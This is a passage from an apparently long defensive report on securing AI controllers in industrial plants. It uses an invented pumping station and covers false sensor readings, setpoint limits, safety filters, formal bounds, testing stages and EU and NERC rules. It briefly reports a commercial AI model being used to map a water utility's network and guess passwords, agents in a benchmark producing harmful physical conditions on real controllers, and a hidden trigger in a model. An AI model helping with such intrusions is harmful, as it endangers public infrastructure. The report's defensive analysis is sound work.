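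Attackers can also reach many sites at once without AI. CERT Polska says energy companies commonly reuse accounts and passwords across several facilities, which may be how attackers reached so many Polish farms on the same day. In September 2025, ransomware at one supplier, Collins Aerospace, disrupted check-in and boarding at several European airports for up to 16 days. A shared AI model poses the same kind of risk as other shared suppliers, but is harder to check because staff can't find a fault in its learned parameters by reading the code.

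On present evidence, the sceptical argument is right about most plants. If a plant has a controller on the internet with a default password, testing its AI against adversarial inputs can wait. The argument is weakest for a plant that has protected its controllers well but lets an AI act on data from outside. In such a plant, the AI may be the easiest remaining route for an attacker, and the assessor should examine it even though no attacker is known to have used that route.

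### AI as a tool for attackers

Attackers can also use AI to break into plants that don't use AI themselves. This makes conventional attacks easier, mainly by giving intruders knowledge they used to lack, more than it creates a third kind of attack.

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models in a campaign against Mexican government bodies, including the water utility that serves Monterrey. The attacker was looking for data to steal in the utility's office network. Claude identified one system there as a gateway to the industrial equipment and a valuable target. The attacker then had Claude try to get in by guessing passwords, but the attempt failed.

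Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the OT network, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*. Dragos also found that the models had produced no new techniques for attacking industrial systems, but had greatly sped up the use of known ones. The password guessing was ordinary, but the AI's identification of the gateway was more significant because the attacker apparently hadn't known it was there.

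The August 2026 advisory on Siemens controllers describes a more direct threat, in which attackers were using AI to write scripts that could read from and write to controllers exposed to the internet. The agencies judged that this was probably reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption. They also wrote that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to develop such tools.

An attacker who has a working script still has to know what to change. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) tested whether AI agents could both write the script and work out what to change. Agents with network access to real controllers running simulated processes produced and sustained a harmful physical condition in 75 of 240 runs (31%). They didn't have to break into the network first, and a simulated process has no relief valves or attentive operators unless someone adds them. Even so, the result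 suggests that the need for process knowledge will protect plants less than it did when the ZionSiphon developers had to supply their own.

Easier direct attacks strengthen the case for securing exposed controllers first, because they give an intruder even less reason to deceive a plant's AI. As plants secure those controllers, attackers may use the same tools to study stolen plant data and design false readings. Cary and Cebul describe an early version of this, in which researchers built a model of a water treatment testbed using only data from its historian. They used the model to find 27 combinations of settings that would overflow a tank, and further tests showed that the attacks also worked on the real testbed. Those attacks used direct commands rather than false readings, so protecting the historian guards against both kinds of attack.

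## Limiting what a deceived AI can do

A plant's designers can limit the damage even when an attacker deceives its AI. They should first remove any inputs and outputs the AI doesn't need, because nobody then has to guard them, and should change the model itself last.

### Whether the plant needs AI

CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to ask first whether an established technology would meet the need, considering security, performance, complexity, cost and safety.

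At the invented pumping station, a timer could fill the tank to 95% overnight and then run one pump by day. If day and night each last 12 hours, the level would fall by 5 percentage points an hour and end the day at 35%, just above the alarm. The station would no longer need price or demand forecasts, training data or a model file, so nobody could attack it through them. But it would miss some cheap electricity, and the tank could run low in hot weather. If the town drew 400 m³ an hour instead of 300, the level would reach the alarm after six and a half hours, and staff would have to start a second pump.

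The case for AI is stronger at some plants. ENEOS Materials adopted it for its distillation column after model-based control and fixed rules had failed there.

Even a worthwhile AI may not need write access. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies, recommends that monitoring, analytics and business systems have no direct control over equipment. A deceived model can then affect the process only through a person. The station's scheduler makes 96 decisions a day, so if an operator spent two minutes checking and entering each one, the work would take more than three hours a day. If that is too much, the designer can let the AI write only to the pump schedule.

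### One-way and brokered data flow

For an AI that only monitors or advises, NCSC recommends copying the plant's historian to a second one in a buffer network between the plant and the office. Data flows only from the plant to the copy, and outside systems query only the copy. An intruder who takes over the AI then has no connection to the controllers.

Network settings can restrict data to flowing one way, from the plant to the AI, but someone can change them by mistake. A data diode enforces the direction in hardware. NCSC stresses that a diode ensures only direction, so false readings pass through as easily as true ones. If an operator types the AI's advice into the control system, any bad advice still reaches the plant.

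A cloud AI that adjusts equipment needs a return path into the plant. NCSC calls adding a second diode for this an "anti-pattern" if software on the plant's side has to process whatever arrives, because an attacker may be able to exploit a flaw in that software. A controlling AI is therefore easier to protect if it runs inside the plant.

A plant's AI may need outside data, such as electricity price forecasts. These can come through a broker, a server in a buffer network between the plant and the internet. The broker downloads the forecast and checks it, and the plant collects it over a connection that the plant itself opens, so outsiders have no open port to connect to. The broker might accept only 24 numbers, each within the range of past prices. This would block malicious code and absurd prices, but not a plausible false forecast.

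NCSC also wants operators to be able to cut outside connections during an attack, so the designer has to decide what the AI does once they are cut. The station could return to the timer whenever its forecast was more than a day old.

### Limits on setpoints

Control systems already check the values that operators type in. In his 2026 report for SANS, Hoffman recommends checking AI setpoints against equipment specifications in the same way, according to Help Net Security. He also recommends further checks between the AI and the controller:

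- Reject values outside the equipment's limits.
- Cap how fast values can change.
- Flag anything outside the normal operating range.
- Require a person to sign off on safety-related changes.

The first two checks accept a requested setpoint $u$ only if

$$u_{\min} \le u \le u_{\max} \quad\text{and}\quad |u-u_{\text{prev}}| \le r$$

where $u_{\text{prev}}$ is the current setpoint and $r$ the largest change allowed at one time.

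Suppose a heater has a setpoint of 70°C, limits of 60 and 90°C, and a normal range that ends at 80°C. If the AI can change the setpoint by at most 1°C every 10 minutes, a deceived AI needs 200 minutes to reach 90°C. The flag appears after 110 minutes, at 81°C, which leaves the staff 90 minutes to respond. Without that cap, the setpoint could reach 90°C in one step.

The same cap would delay a legitimate correction. If the process suddenly needed to be 5°C cooler, the AI would take 50 minutes to get there. The designer can allow faster changes in the safe direction if one direction is always safe.

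Limits on single values can also miss dangerous combinations. As the overflowing tank showed, a cap on inflow is less useful if an attacker can stop the outflow. Even a single permitted value can be harmful. At the station, running zero pumps is within the allowed range of 0 to 3, but it empties the tank. If at least one pump had to run by day, the tank would take six hours instead of two to fall from 60% to the alarm level, but the station would save less on electricity.

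The limits must be set where the AI's account can't change them, such as in the PLC. An intruder who can reprogram the PLC could still remove them. Help Net Security reports no test of how well Hoffman's checks work, although anyone can verify in a few minutes that a range limit rejects a bad value.

### Human approval

A person can refuse a change that is within every limit but makes no sense. Hoffman reserves human sign-off for safety-related changes, which keeps the number of requests manageable. If only large changes need approval, an attacker could split a large change into small ones, so the rule should count the total change since the last approval.

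A hurried operator may approve the AI's request without checking it. Even a careful operator can be misled if the approval screen uses the same data as the AI. If an attacker freezes the station's level reading at 60%, a request to keep the pumps off looks reasonable. The screen should include at least one reading that the AI doesn't use, such as one from a separate gauge.

Approval by telephone is also vulnerable to voice cloning. Help Net Security notes that staff often approve field changes and after-hours remote access by phone or radio once they recognise the caller's voice, and that cloning a voice takes less recorded speech than before. Calling back on a known number would help, though it takes time in an emergency.

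CISA suggests sending the recommendations of more passive AI systems through the plant's existing change-management process. It urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice.

### Trips with their own sensors

A trip can work even if neither the AI nor an operator recognises the problem, but it needs its own sensor, as the tank example showed.

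Shutting down helps only if the stopped state is safe. The station's float switch stops the pumps at 95%, but the town needs them to run. A second float switch at 25%, wired directly to the pump starters, could start two pumps regardless of what the AI or the PLC commanded. On an ordinary day, the level would then rise by 5 percentage points an hour.

The second switch would need regular testing, and it would not work if the pumps had no power. It also would not prevent higher electricity bills or extra wear on the pumps, which can occur at any level. A fault or tampering could make the switch start the pumps unnecessarily, but the upper switch would still prevent an overflow.

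### Checking whether the readings are true

Protections that rely on the AI's readings need a way to check whether those readings are true. A second sensor can reveal a disagreement, but not which sensor is wrong. With three sensors, the system can reject one false reading by accepting the value on which the other two agree. If an attacker alters two of the three to agree, the system accepts the false value.

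*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong et al., 2024) gives the general rule. If an attacker can alter any $s$ sensors, a defender can always work out the true state only if the readings would still determine it after any $2s$ sensors were removed. When all the gauges measure the same level, the defender needs at least $2s+1$ of them, so three gauges can correct one false reading and five can correct two. If all five send their readings through one gateway, an intruder there could alter every reading.

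A physical balance can do part of the same job with sensors that the plant already has. Water that enters the station's tank must either leave it or raise the level. Over a period $\Delta t$, the mismatch between the readings is

$$R = V\,\frac{\Delta L}{100} - (Q_{\text{in}}-Q_{\text{out}})\,\Delta t$$

where $V$ is the tank's volume (2,000 m³), $\Delta L$ the change in the reported level in percentage points, and $Q_{\text{in}}$ and $Q_{\text{out}}$ the measured flows. Suppose the check raises an alarm when the mismatch exceeds 20 m³ in an hour, the equivalent of one percentage point. An intruder then stops every pump for an hour during the day, and the true level falls by 15 points.

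| False reading | Inflow shown | Outflow shown | Level change shown | Mismatch | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level frozen | 0 m³ | 300 m³ | 0 points | 300 m³ | Yes |
| Level frozen and inflow raised | 300 m³ | 300 m³ | 0 points | 0 m³ | No |
| Level 20 points too high throughout | 0 m³ | 300 m³ | −15 points | 0 m³ | No |
| Level error growing by 0.9 points an hour | 0 m³ | 300 m³ | −14.1 points | 18 m³ | No |

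The balance detects a frozen gauge but misses two sensors that an attacker has altered consistently. It also misses a constant error, because it compares only changes. A 20-point error introduced all at once would trigger the alarm, but an attacker who added 0.9 points an hour could reach 20 points in about 22 hours without triggering it.

An additional alarm that added up the mismatches and went off when they passed 100 m³ in a day would catch the growing error in the sixth hour, when the gauge was only about 5 points too high. But the town uses 4,800 m³ a day, so an outflow meter that read 3% low would set off the same alarm without any attack. A cheaper way to find a constant error is to compare the gauge with a float switch at a known height. When a switch fixed at 50% changes position, the gauge should read 50%.

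The balance check doesn't use price forecasts, so it can't detect a false one. If the AI leaves the pumps off because a false forecast predicts cheaper electricity tomorrow, the flow and level readings are still true.

### What authentication adds

Many industrial protocols let anyone on the network send a message that appears to come from a sensor. A digital signature shows which device sent a reading and whether anyone changed it on the way, but not whether the reading is true. For example, if someone warms a thermometer by hand, it will sign the wrong temperature.

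Secure versions of common industrial protocols have existed since the early 2000s, but few plants use them. CISA interviewed operators in five sectors about why, and Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* summarises the interviews. Upgrading a component can cost as much as the original did. Some protective messages on power grids must arrive within 3 milliseconds, and operators worried that devices with little processing power couldn't sign them in time. They also worried that an expired certificate could make a device reject a critical safety message.

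A plant can sign its messages without encrypting them, so they stay readable. Many operators assumed that secure communication requires encryption, which can make faults harder to trace. CISA recommends signing OT messages broadly, encrypting sensitive data such as passwords, and starting with remote access and firmware uploads. A gateway can sign traffic for old devices, but someone between the device and the gateway can still alter a reading before the gateway signs it.

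### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance lets an AI control a process only while the process stays well inside a region that engineers have proved safe. A monitor checks each action the AI proposes. If the action would bring the process too close to the edge of that region, the monitor hands control to a simple controller that engineers can verify far more easily than a neural network. A related design, the safety filter, replaces the AI's action with the nearest one that passes the check.

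The check often uses a barrier function. Let $x_t$ be the state of the process at step $t$ and $h(x_t)$ its safety margin, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at the edge. In a common form, each action must satisfy

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_t), \qquad 0<\gamma<1$$

Each step may use up at most a fraction $\gamma$ of the remaining margin. After $k$ steps, the margin is at least $(1-\gamma)^k$ times its starting value, so a process that starts inside the region stays there.

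Suppose the station's level must stay above 20%, so the margin is the level minus 20. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and a decision every 15 minutes, the filter would require the following by day.

| Level | Margin | Largest fall allowed | Fewest pumps | Resulting change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 points | 4 points | 0 | −3.75 points |
| 50% | 30 points | 3 points | 1 | −1.25 points |
| 30% | 10 points | 1 point | 2 | +1.25 points |

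The AI can still choose when to pump, but has less freedom as the tank empties. The drawback is that one pump has to run by day whenever the level is below 57.5%, however expensive electricity is. The guarantee also depends on the designer's assumptions. If a pipe burst and the town drew 700 m³ an hour, all three pumps couldn't hold the level.

A false reading defeats the filter because the filter doesn't know $x_t$. It has only an estimate, $\hat{x}_t$, and it checks

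$$h(\hat{x}_{t+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(\hat{x}_t)$$

If an attacker freezes the level reading at 60%, the estimated margin is 40 points at every decision, and the filter keeps letting the AI leave the pumps off. The true level passes 20% after 2 hours 40 minutes, and the tank is empty after four hours. The float switch at 25%, which doesn't use the gauge, would have started two pumps after 2 hours 20 minutes.

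*Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to require an action that passes the check for every state consistent with the readings. Suppose the station has two gauges, reading 60% and 30%, and at most one is false. The filter has to allow for either level, so it runs at least two pumps.

Sometimes no action is safe for every possible state. If the station also had to keep the level below 90%, with the same rule at the upper edge, the filter would have no safe action when the gauges read 85% and 25%. A true level of 25% would require at least two pumps, but running two would raise the level too fast if it were actually 85%. The station could leave the upper limit to its float switch or add a third gauge.

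Tan and colleagues show that a safety filter can protect a process without knowing its whole state, as long as the remaining uncertainty never affects the safety margin. Their proof allows for an attacker who knows the entire system, including the defence, and can make the compromised sensors report any value. But it covers only linear systems in which the set of compromised sensors doesn't change, and their example is a simple vehicle. The number of possible sets of compromised sensors also grows quickly with the size of the system. An attacker could choose four sensors out of 40 in 91,390 ways.

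*Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the approach to nonlinear systems, which include most chemical processes. In the paper's tests, a filter kept a drone out of unsafe regions while one of the drone's two sensor units was under attack. This is encouraging for small systems with well-understood motion, but a distillation column has many more linked variables and a less certain model.

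### Hardening the model

Hardening a model makes it respond less to false readings but doesn't reduce its control authority, so it is a poor substitute for limits and trips.

Adversarial training, the most common method, worked well in the voltage tests but backfired on the simulated drone. It can also reduce performance when there is no attack. Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, altered the commands of a controller that lands a simulated spacecraft. Without adversarial training, the attack cut the controller's average score from 2.21 to 0.74, in the range that usually means a crash. A version trained against the attack scored 2.39 under it and did no worse in normal flight. But training against a second type of attack, which spread its changes more evenly across the engines, reduced the score in normal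 flight to 1.74.

An ensemble combines several defences or models. In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) tested an ensemble of three defences on a simulated self-driving car. Each defence was meant to remove the attacker's changes from the car's observations, and the controller used the average of their results. One defence added random noise, another was an autoencoder trained on normal driving, and the third kept only the main patterns in the data.

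| | Collision rate on a highway | Collision rate when merging |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Attack, one defence | 0.24–0.26 | 0.39 |
| Attack, all three defences | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The ensemble worked much better than any single defence and didn't require retraining the controller. But the test used the single-step attack, which was weaker than the repeated-step attack in the voltage tests. The attacker also computed the attack against the undefended controller, so it wasn't designed to get past the ensemble. The published tables don't give the ensemble's collision rate without an attack, so a buyer couldn't tell how the defence affects safety in normal driving.

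### Formal bounds

A formal bound covers every attack up to a given size, including ones that nobody has tried. For a model $f$ that receives readings $s$, verification software looks for a number $B$ such that

$$|f(s+\eta)-f(s)| \le B \quad\text{whenever every } |\eta_i| \le \delta$$

For the earlier controller with 40 equally weighted readings, $B$ is 0.20. If the pump scheduler had the same bound, the software could certify an output of 2.1, which would always round to two pumps, but not 2.4, which could round to two or three.

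Bounds for neural networks are harder to compute. A fast method computes the possible range of values one layer at a time, but it can greatly overestimate the range of the output. For example, if a network copies a reading twice and subtracts one copy from the other, the result is always zero, but a method that treats the copies as independent would report a possible error of $2\delta$. Exact methods avoid this, but they can become impractical for large networks.

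A bound on a single decision also doesn't limit what happens over many decisions. Ramasubramanian, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Safety-Critical Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances*, bound the response of the whole control loop instead. Their controllers satisfy

$$\frac{\lVert z\rVert}{\lVert w\rVert} < c$$

where $w$ is the attacker's disturbance over time, $z$ the resulting output and $c$ a limit that the designer chooses. They tried the method on a model of the Tennessee Eastman chemical plant. An assessor should ask for the value of $c$, because a controller with $c=5$ meets the definition even if it amplifies a disturbance almost fivefold. The method also assumes a linear process and a controller that sees the true state, so its guarantee doesn't extend to false readings.

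A small certified $\delta$ does little to protect against the frozen gauge, which is off by 15 points after one hour. A bound is most useful alongside a separate check that rejects errors larger than $\delta$.

### The joint guidance and its evidence

The voluntary guidance that CISA, Australia's ACSC and seven partner agencies issued in December 2025 covers most of these protections. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether and how to use it in OT, set up governance and assurance, and build in oversight and fail-safes. BP, several security vendors and Australian infrastructure organisations contributed to the guidance.

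The guidance does not measure how much its advice reduces risk. Its one worked example, an AI that predicts generator failures, is fictional. Figures such as a 25% reduction in downtime are targets. Other research supports some of the advice.

| Advice | Evidence on its effect |
|---|---|
| Consider established technology before AI | No measurement; fewer inputs leave less to attack |
| Push data out without lasting access into the plant | No measurement; closes a route in but doesn't detect false data |
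| Keep a person in the loop | No measurement for approving AI outputs |
| Check outputs with alternative sensors | Independent meters and a small trial change sharply cut approvals of unsafe requests in Xia's solar simulation |
| Use anomaly detection | False readings hid live attacks from Erba and colleagues' monitor |
| Use explainable AI | The guidance calls its adequacy for OT an open question |

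According to the guidance, software safety thresholds can shift from setpoints to anomaly detection as operators gain experience. An anomaly detector can notice faults that a fixed limit would miss, but an attacker can also deceive it, so a plant should keep its fixed limits when it adds a detector.

The guidance asks vendors to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Disclosure could alert every site that uses the same model, but only if the vendor recognises the problem. The guidance also acknowledges that current AI standards mostly concern office systems and that AI may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure. Operators therefore can't simply ask for a certificate.

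The agencies also advise operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, but let each site choose the values. The station could switch to its timer if the water balance failed for two hours in a row, or if the safety filter overrode the AI more than five times in a day. The timer would keep working even if the level reading were false, because it doesn't use the gauge. Staff would still have to watch the tank in hot weather, using a gauge they had checked.

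## Testing, approving and operating an AI controller

Few organisations have checked that their limits, trips and fallbacks work. Nozomi Networks reports that just over a third of respondents to the Takepoint survey had controls to protect AI tools from manipulation, but only 7.6% were very confident in those controls because someone had tested them.

A site can give an AI control in stages, so that the worst problems show up in the cheapest tests. CISA advises testing first in simple simulations, then on realistic equipment outside production, and only then on the live plant.

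| Stage | What to test | What stops the project |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Normal days, faults, extreme demand and deliberately altered inputs | A realistic attacker could take the process past a limit before an independent protection acts |
| Hardware in the loop | Timing, lost data, limits, fallback and the off switch | A forbidden command reaches an output, or the fallback doesn't start |
| Advice only | Recommendations on live data, and whether operators refuse bad ones | Operators accept planted errors, or nobody can explain a harmful recommendation |
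| Limited control | Real decisions within a narrow range | The AI's action sets off a trip, or staff can't take over in time |

After a stop, the team has to fix the cause and repeat every test that the fix could affect.

### From simulator to limited control

The team needs to check the simulator against plant records before anyone relies on its results. It then tests the AI against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defences and revises the attack after each failure. Testing against a fixed set of old attacks can make a defence look better than it is, as Xia's solar simulation showed.

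The input map determines which readings the attacker may alter together. At the invented pumping station, one test would let the attacker alter only the price forecast, and another would let them alter every reading that passes through the gateway. The test report should state how much the attacker knew, how many attempts they made and which starting levels the test covered. People who didn't build the model should run these tests, and the site should keep every successful attack to try on later versions.

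In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the AI sends its commands to a real controller while a simulator supplies the readings. This can reveal timing faults that a pure simulation misses. Suppose the station's PLC switches to the timer after 20 minutes without a command from the AI. If the last command stopped every pump during the day, the tank level falls by 5 percentage points before the timer starts a pump. To keep the level above the 30% alarm until then, the PLC must reject any command to stop all the pumps when the level is below 35%. The team should also test a link that keeps repeating the last command, because the PLC may treat the repeats as new decisions by the AI.

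At the advice stage, the model reads live data but can't act on the plant. ENEOS Materials spent six months at this stage. At the station, this stage would need to include the hottest weeks, when the tank empties fastest. Attack tests can continue on a separate copy of the model, using recorded data. To test the operators, a supervisor can occasionally add a wrong recommendation that the PLC would reject anyway. Because the operators' decisions still shape what happens next, this stage can't show how the AI's own errors would build up.

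The station can test that feedback by first giving the AI limited control. It could let the AI choose whether to run one pump or two, but only on weekday day shifts and while the tank is above 60%. If someone froze the gauge reading under these limits, the tank would take seven hours to fall from 60% to the float switch at 25%. With full control, the AI could stop every pump, and the same fall would take only 2 hours 20 minutes. The station can then widen one limit at a time, recalculating the fall time before each change.

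### Four acceptance measures

**Worst-case change of output** is the furthest an attacker can move the AI's output. If $G$ is a group of readings that one attacker could alter together, then

$$\Delta_G=\max_{\eta}\,|f(s+\eta)-f(s)|$$

where $\eta$ changes only the readings in $G$, each by no more than an agreed amount. An attack that moves the output by 0.15 proves that the worst case is at least 0.15. A formal bound of 0.20 proves that it's at most 0.20. A supplier who reports only the attack result hasn't ruled out something worse.

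**Time to a limit** has to exceed the time that staff need:

$$t_{\text{limit}}>t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{respond}}$$

Suppose the station's water balance takes an hour to reveal a false reading, and staff need another 45 minutes to start a pump by hand. With every pump off during the day, the tank falls from 60% to 20% in 2 hours 40 minutes, which leaves 55 minutes to spare. From 40%, it reaches 20% in 1 hour 20 minutes, and staff would start the pump 25 minutes too late.

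**Share of attacks caught** should include only attacks detected early enough to meet that condition, and the false-alarm rate should be reported with it. A monitor that checks the station every 15 minutes makes about 35,000 checks a year. If 1% of them raise false alarms, staff will face about 350 false alarms a year, perhaps with no real attacks. CISA advises operators to compare false positives with how often true positives occur.

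**Time to recover** runs from the end of the attack until the process is back to normal. Tjhay and colleagues also measure the area between the AI's performance with and without an attack, which reflects both the depth and the length of a failure. The same method can be applied to a tank's level. After falling steadily from 60% to 20%, the tank would take another 2 hours 40 minutes to refill by day with three pumps, but eight hours with two. The area between its level and 60% is about 107 percentage-point hours in the first case and 213 in the second. Having one pump out for repair therefore doubles this area for the same AI and the same attack.

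### What 300 clean tests prove

A supplier may offer a long run of tests without a failure as evidence. If each test fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in 300 tests is

$$(1-p)^{300}$$

To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence, set the expression equal to 0.05:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx0.00994$$

The tests therefore support a failure rate below about 1%. When no test fails, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so showing a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. One failure in the 300 tests would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

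Whether a 1% limit is acceptable depends on what counts as a test. If each test is one pumping decision, the limit allows almost one failure a day, because the scheduler makes 96 decisions a day. If each test is a whole day, it allows three or four bad days a year. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real operation, and testing on 300 mild spring days reveals little about how the scheduler would perform in a heatwave.

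None of this applies to a deliberate attacker, who doesn't choose inputs at random. Let $F$ be the set of inputs that make the AI fail and $R$ the set an attacker can produce. Random testing estimates how often ordinary inputs fall in $F$. An attacker needs only one input that is in both $F$ and $R$, and can use it in every attack.

Three hundred random tests would have a 0.03% chance of finding the hidden price trigger described earlier, but someone who knew the pattern could set it off on the first attempt. Similarly, Tjhay and colleagues' simulated grid mostly survived random faults but usually failed against a learned attacker.

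Replacing the random tests with 300 failed attacks doesn't justify the 1% figure either, because the attempts aren't independent samples of what future attackers will do, and a more skilled attacker might succeed on the next one. Failed attacks are still useful evidence about the methods, access and effort tested, but they can't be used to calculate the probability that a future attack will succeed. The site has to manage the remaining risk with limits that hold whatever the AI does.

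### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers have to address attacks such as manipulating training data, corrupting pre-trained components and designing inputs to cause mistakes. Tjhay and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't explain in detail how to measure robustness.

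These duties don't apply yet. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of products covered by the EU laws in Annex I. Both dates are fixed, even if the technical standards are late. A system in use before its date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though separate provisions cover systems for public authorities, which could matter to a municipal waterworks.

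Many AI controllers may not count as high-risk. The infrastructure category covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, among other services, but it doesn't list refineries or chemical plants. Recital 7 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, adds that a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system intended solely for automation or performance optimisation doesn't have a safety function.

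The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples based on draft guidelines:

| Counts as high-risk | Doesn't count as high-risk |
|---|---|
| AI used as a pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Maintenance forecasts for a gas pipeline |
| Prediction of sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Demand forecasts used to optimise a power grid |
| Anomaly detection that supports critical grid decisions, such as shutdowns | Outage warnings that are one precaution among several |

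The distinction can be fine, as the last row shows. The Commission also excludes forecasts of grid imbalances because it sees no direct link to the harm, even though it acknowledges that a malfunction could affect grid stability.

The pumping station's scheduler would probably fall outside the high-risk class if its supplier sold it to reduce electricity bills, even though it could still empty the tank. Because the legal classification depends on the system's intended purpose and the physical risk depends on how much control it has over the equipment, an assessor needs to assess them separately.

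The amendment takes AI in machinery out of the direct scope of the high-risk rules, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). Instead, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI safety components to the EU's machinery law.

In North America, the reliability organisation NERC sets mandatory standards for the bulk power system. Its Critical Infrastructure Protection standards apply to computers according to their possible effect on the grid, whether or not they run AI. The main test is whether losing or misusing a device could harm reliable operation within 15 minutes. An AI that can switch transmission equipment would probably meet this test, while a day-ahead forecasting tool might not. For more important systems, the standards require the owner to authorise changes to a recorded baseline of software and settings. The standards mostly don't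 cover local distribution networks. NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations is only advisory.

### What standards and guidance add

Technical standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes them binding. Following EU standards for the AI Act will, however, give a provider a presumption of conformity once the EU publishes references to them in its Official Journal, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

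| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves open for an AI controller |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443 | Industrial security, with levels based on the attacker a zone should withstand | Whether data from an approved source are true |
| IEC 61508 | Safety functions that rely on electronics or software | How to show that a learned model is reliable enough |
| IEC 61511 | Safety instrumented systems in process plants | How to test an AI on the ordinary control side |
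| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal methods for assessing neural networks' robustness | Performance measures for a controller |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Ways to consider AI in functional safety | Binding requirements, because it is a technical report |

IEC 61508 sets four safety integrity levels. For a safety function that acts less than once a year, the lowest level requires failure on fewer than 1 in 10 demands, and the next requires fewer than 1 in 100. If failure rate were the only requirement, 300 tests without a failure would just reach that second threshold. But the standard also requires evidence about how engineers designed and checked the software, because a software fault can recur whenever the same conditions do. Its 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at the top three levels.

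The simplest approach is to keep the AI out of the safety function. The AI then needs no safety integrity level, but the plant can't count it as a layer of protection. The AI can still weaken the safety case indirectly. If the designers expected one trip demand every ten years and the AI causes two a year, harm becomes 20 times as frequent, even if the trip is as reliable as before. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers such indirect effects. ISO and IEC have been developing a technical specification, TS 22440, to turn the ideas in TR 5469 into requirements.

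CISA's non-binding joint guidance refers operators to documents from the European standards body ETSI, including baseline security requirements for AI models. But current AI standards mostly suit office systems, so operators have to set their own acceptance limits and show how they chose them.

### Keeping the approval valid

An approval applies to one model, with particular inputs and limits, on particular equipment. A change to any of these can make the earlier tests irrelevant.

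| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model | All four stages, with a shorter advice period if the change is small |
| New data source | Input map and attack tests |
| Wider limits | Physical calculation and limited control |
| New controller or gateway software | Hardware-in-the-loop tests |
| New pump, valve or tank | Simulator check, then all tests that used the simulator |

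CISA advises operators to keep refining models with new plant data. Because an attacker could poison that data, a retrained model should not run in the plant until someone has tested and approved it.

Drift can make an approval less reliable even if nobody changes the model. Pumps wear and towns grow, so the AI may face conditions that its tests didn't cover. The site can record the range of each input during testing and raise a warning when live data fall outside that range. It can also track a daily result, such as pump hours per cubic metre delivered. If normal results follow a bell curve, a warning set at three standard deviations from the average would give about one false alarm a year. This warning would miss slow changes, so someone should also compare each month's results with those from the month of approval.

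The logs should contain every input and output, with the time, the model version and any limit that blocked a command. CISA recommends giving the AI its own identity in the logs, separate from those of people and other machines. The AI's account shouldn't be able to edit the logs. Storage space is rarely a good reason to leave data out. Recording 930 sensors once a minute, at 8 bytes a value, takes about 4 GB a year, not counting time stamps.

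The AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Intruders can spend that long preparing an attack, so six months of logs might not reach back to the start of the intrusion, and keeping them for two years would be safer.

### Telling an attack from a fault

When the AI does something strange, the logs can show where the error began.

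| Comparison | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|
| A separate gauge and the PLC's reading | A faulty or manipulated sensor |
| The PLC's reading and the reading the AI received | A fault or tampering on the link |
| The AI's logged output and a replay on the approved model | A changed model or software |
| The AI's output and the command that reached the PLC | A fault or another sender on the command link |

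The replay works only if the model always gives the same output for the same inputs, so the supplier should make this possible. If all four comparisons match, the cause may be a false forecast, a poisoned model or an ordinary mistake by the AI.

These checks locate an error but don't show whether someone caused it. A single sensor that jumps to zero has probably failed. It is more suspicious when several readings shift together while the tank is low and stay consistent with one another, especially if an unfamiliar login came shortly before. These signs can mislead, because some attackers will imitate a common fault and some faults will look like attacks.

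Operators should switch to the fallback without waiting for the answer, because it limits the harm in either case. They can then save the logs and a copy of the running model before anyone restores a clean version. If the fallback uses the suspect gauge, they need to check that gauge by hand. The AI should stay off until the team has found the cause or removed the input it suspects.

### Switching off and running by hand

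Operators need authority to stop the AI without asking a manager or the supplier. The off switch should remove the AI's permission to write to the controller, because closing its screen may not stop it from sending commands. During every drill, the team should time the change to the fallback and confirm that the next command comes from the fallback.

In most plants, staff who lose the AI still have the ordinary controls, but after a wider attack they may have to work without those too. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports that only 15% of the 696 practitioners in the SANS 2026 ICS/OT survey said their critical processes could sustain safe production by hand for more than 48 hours. Another 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% didn't know. An industry coalition soon repeated the 15% figure in a policy report, but it comes from the same survey.

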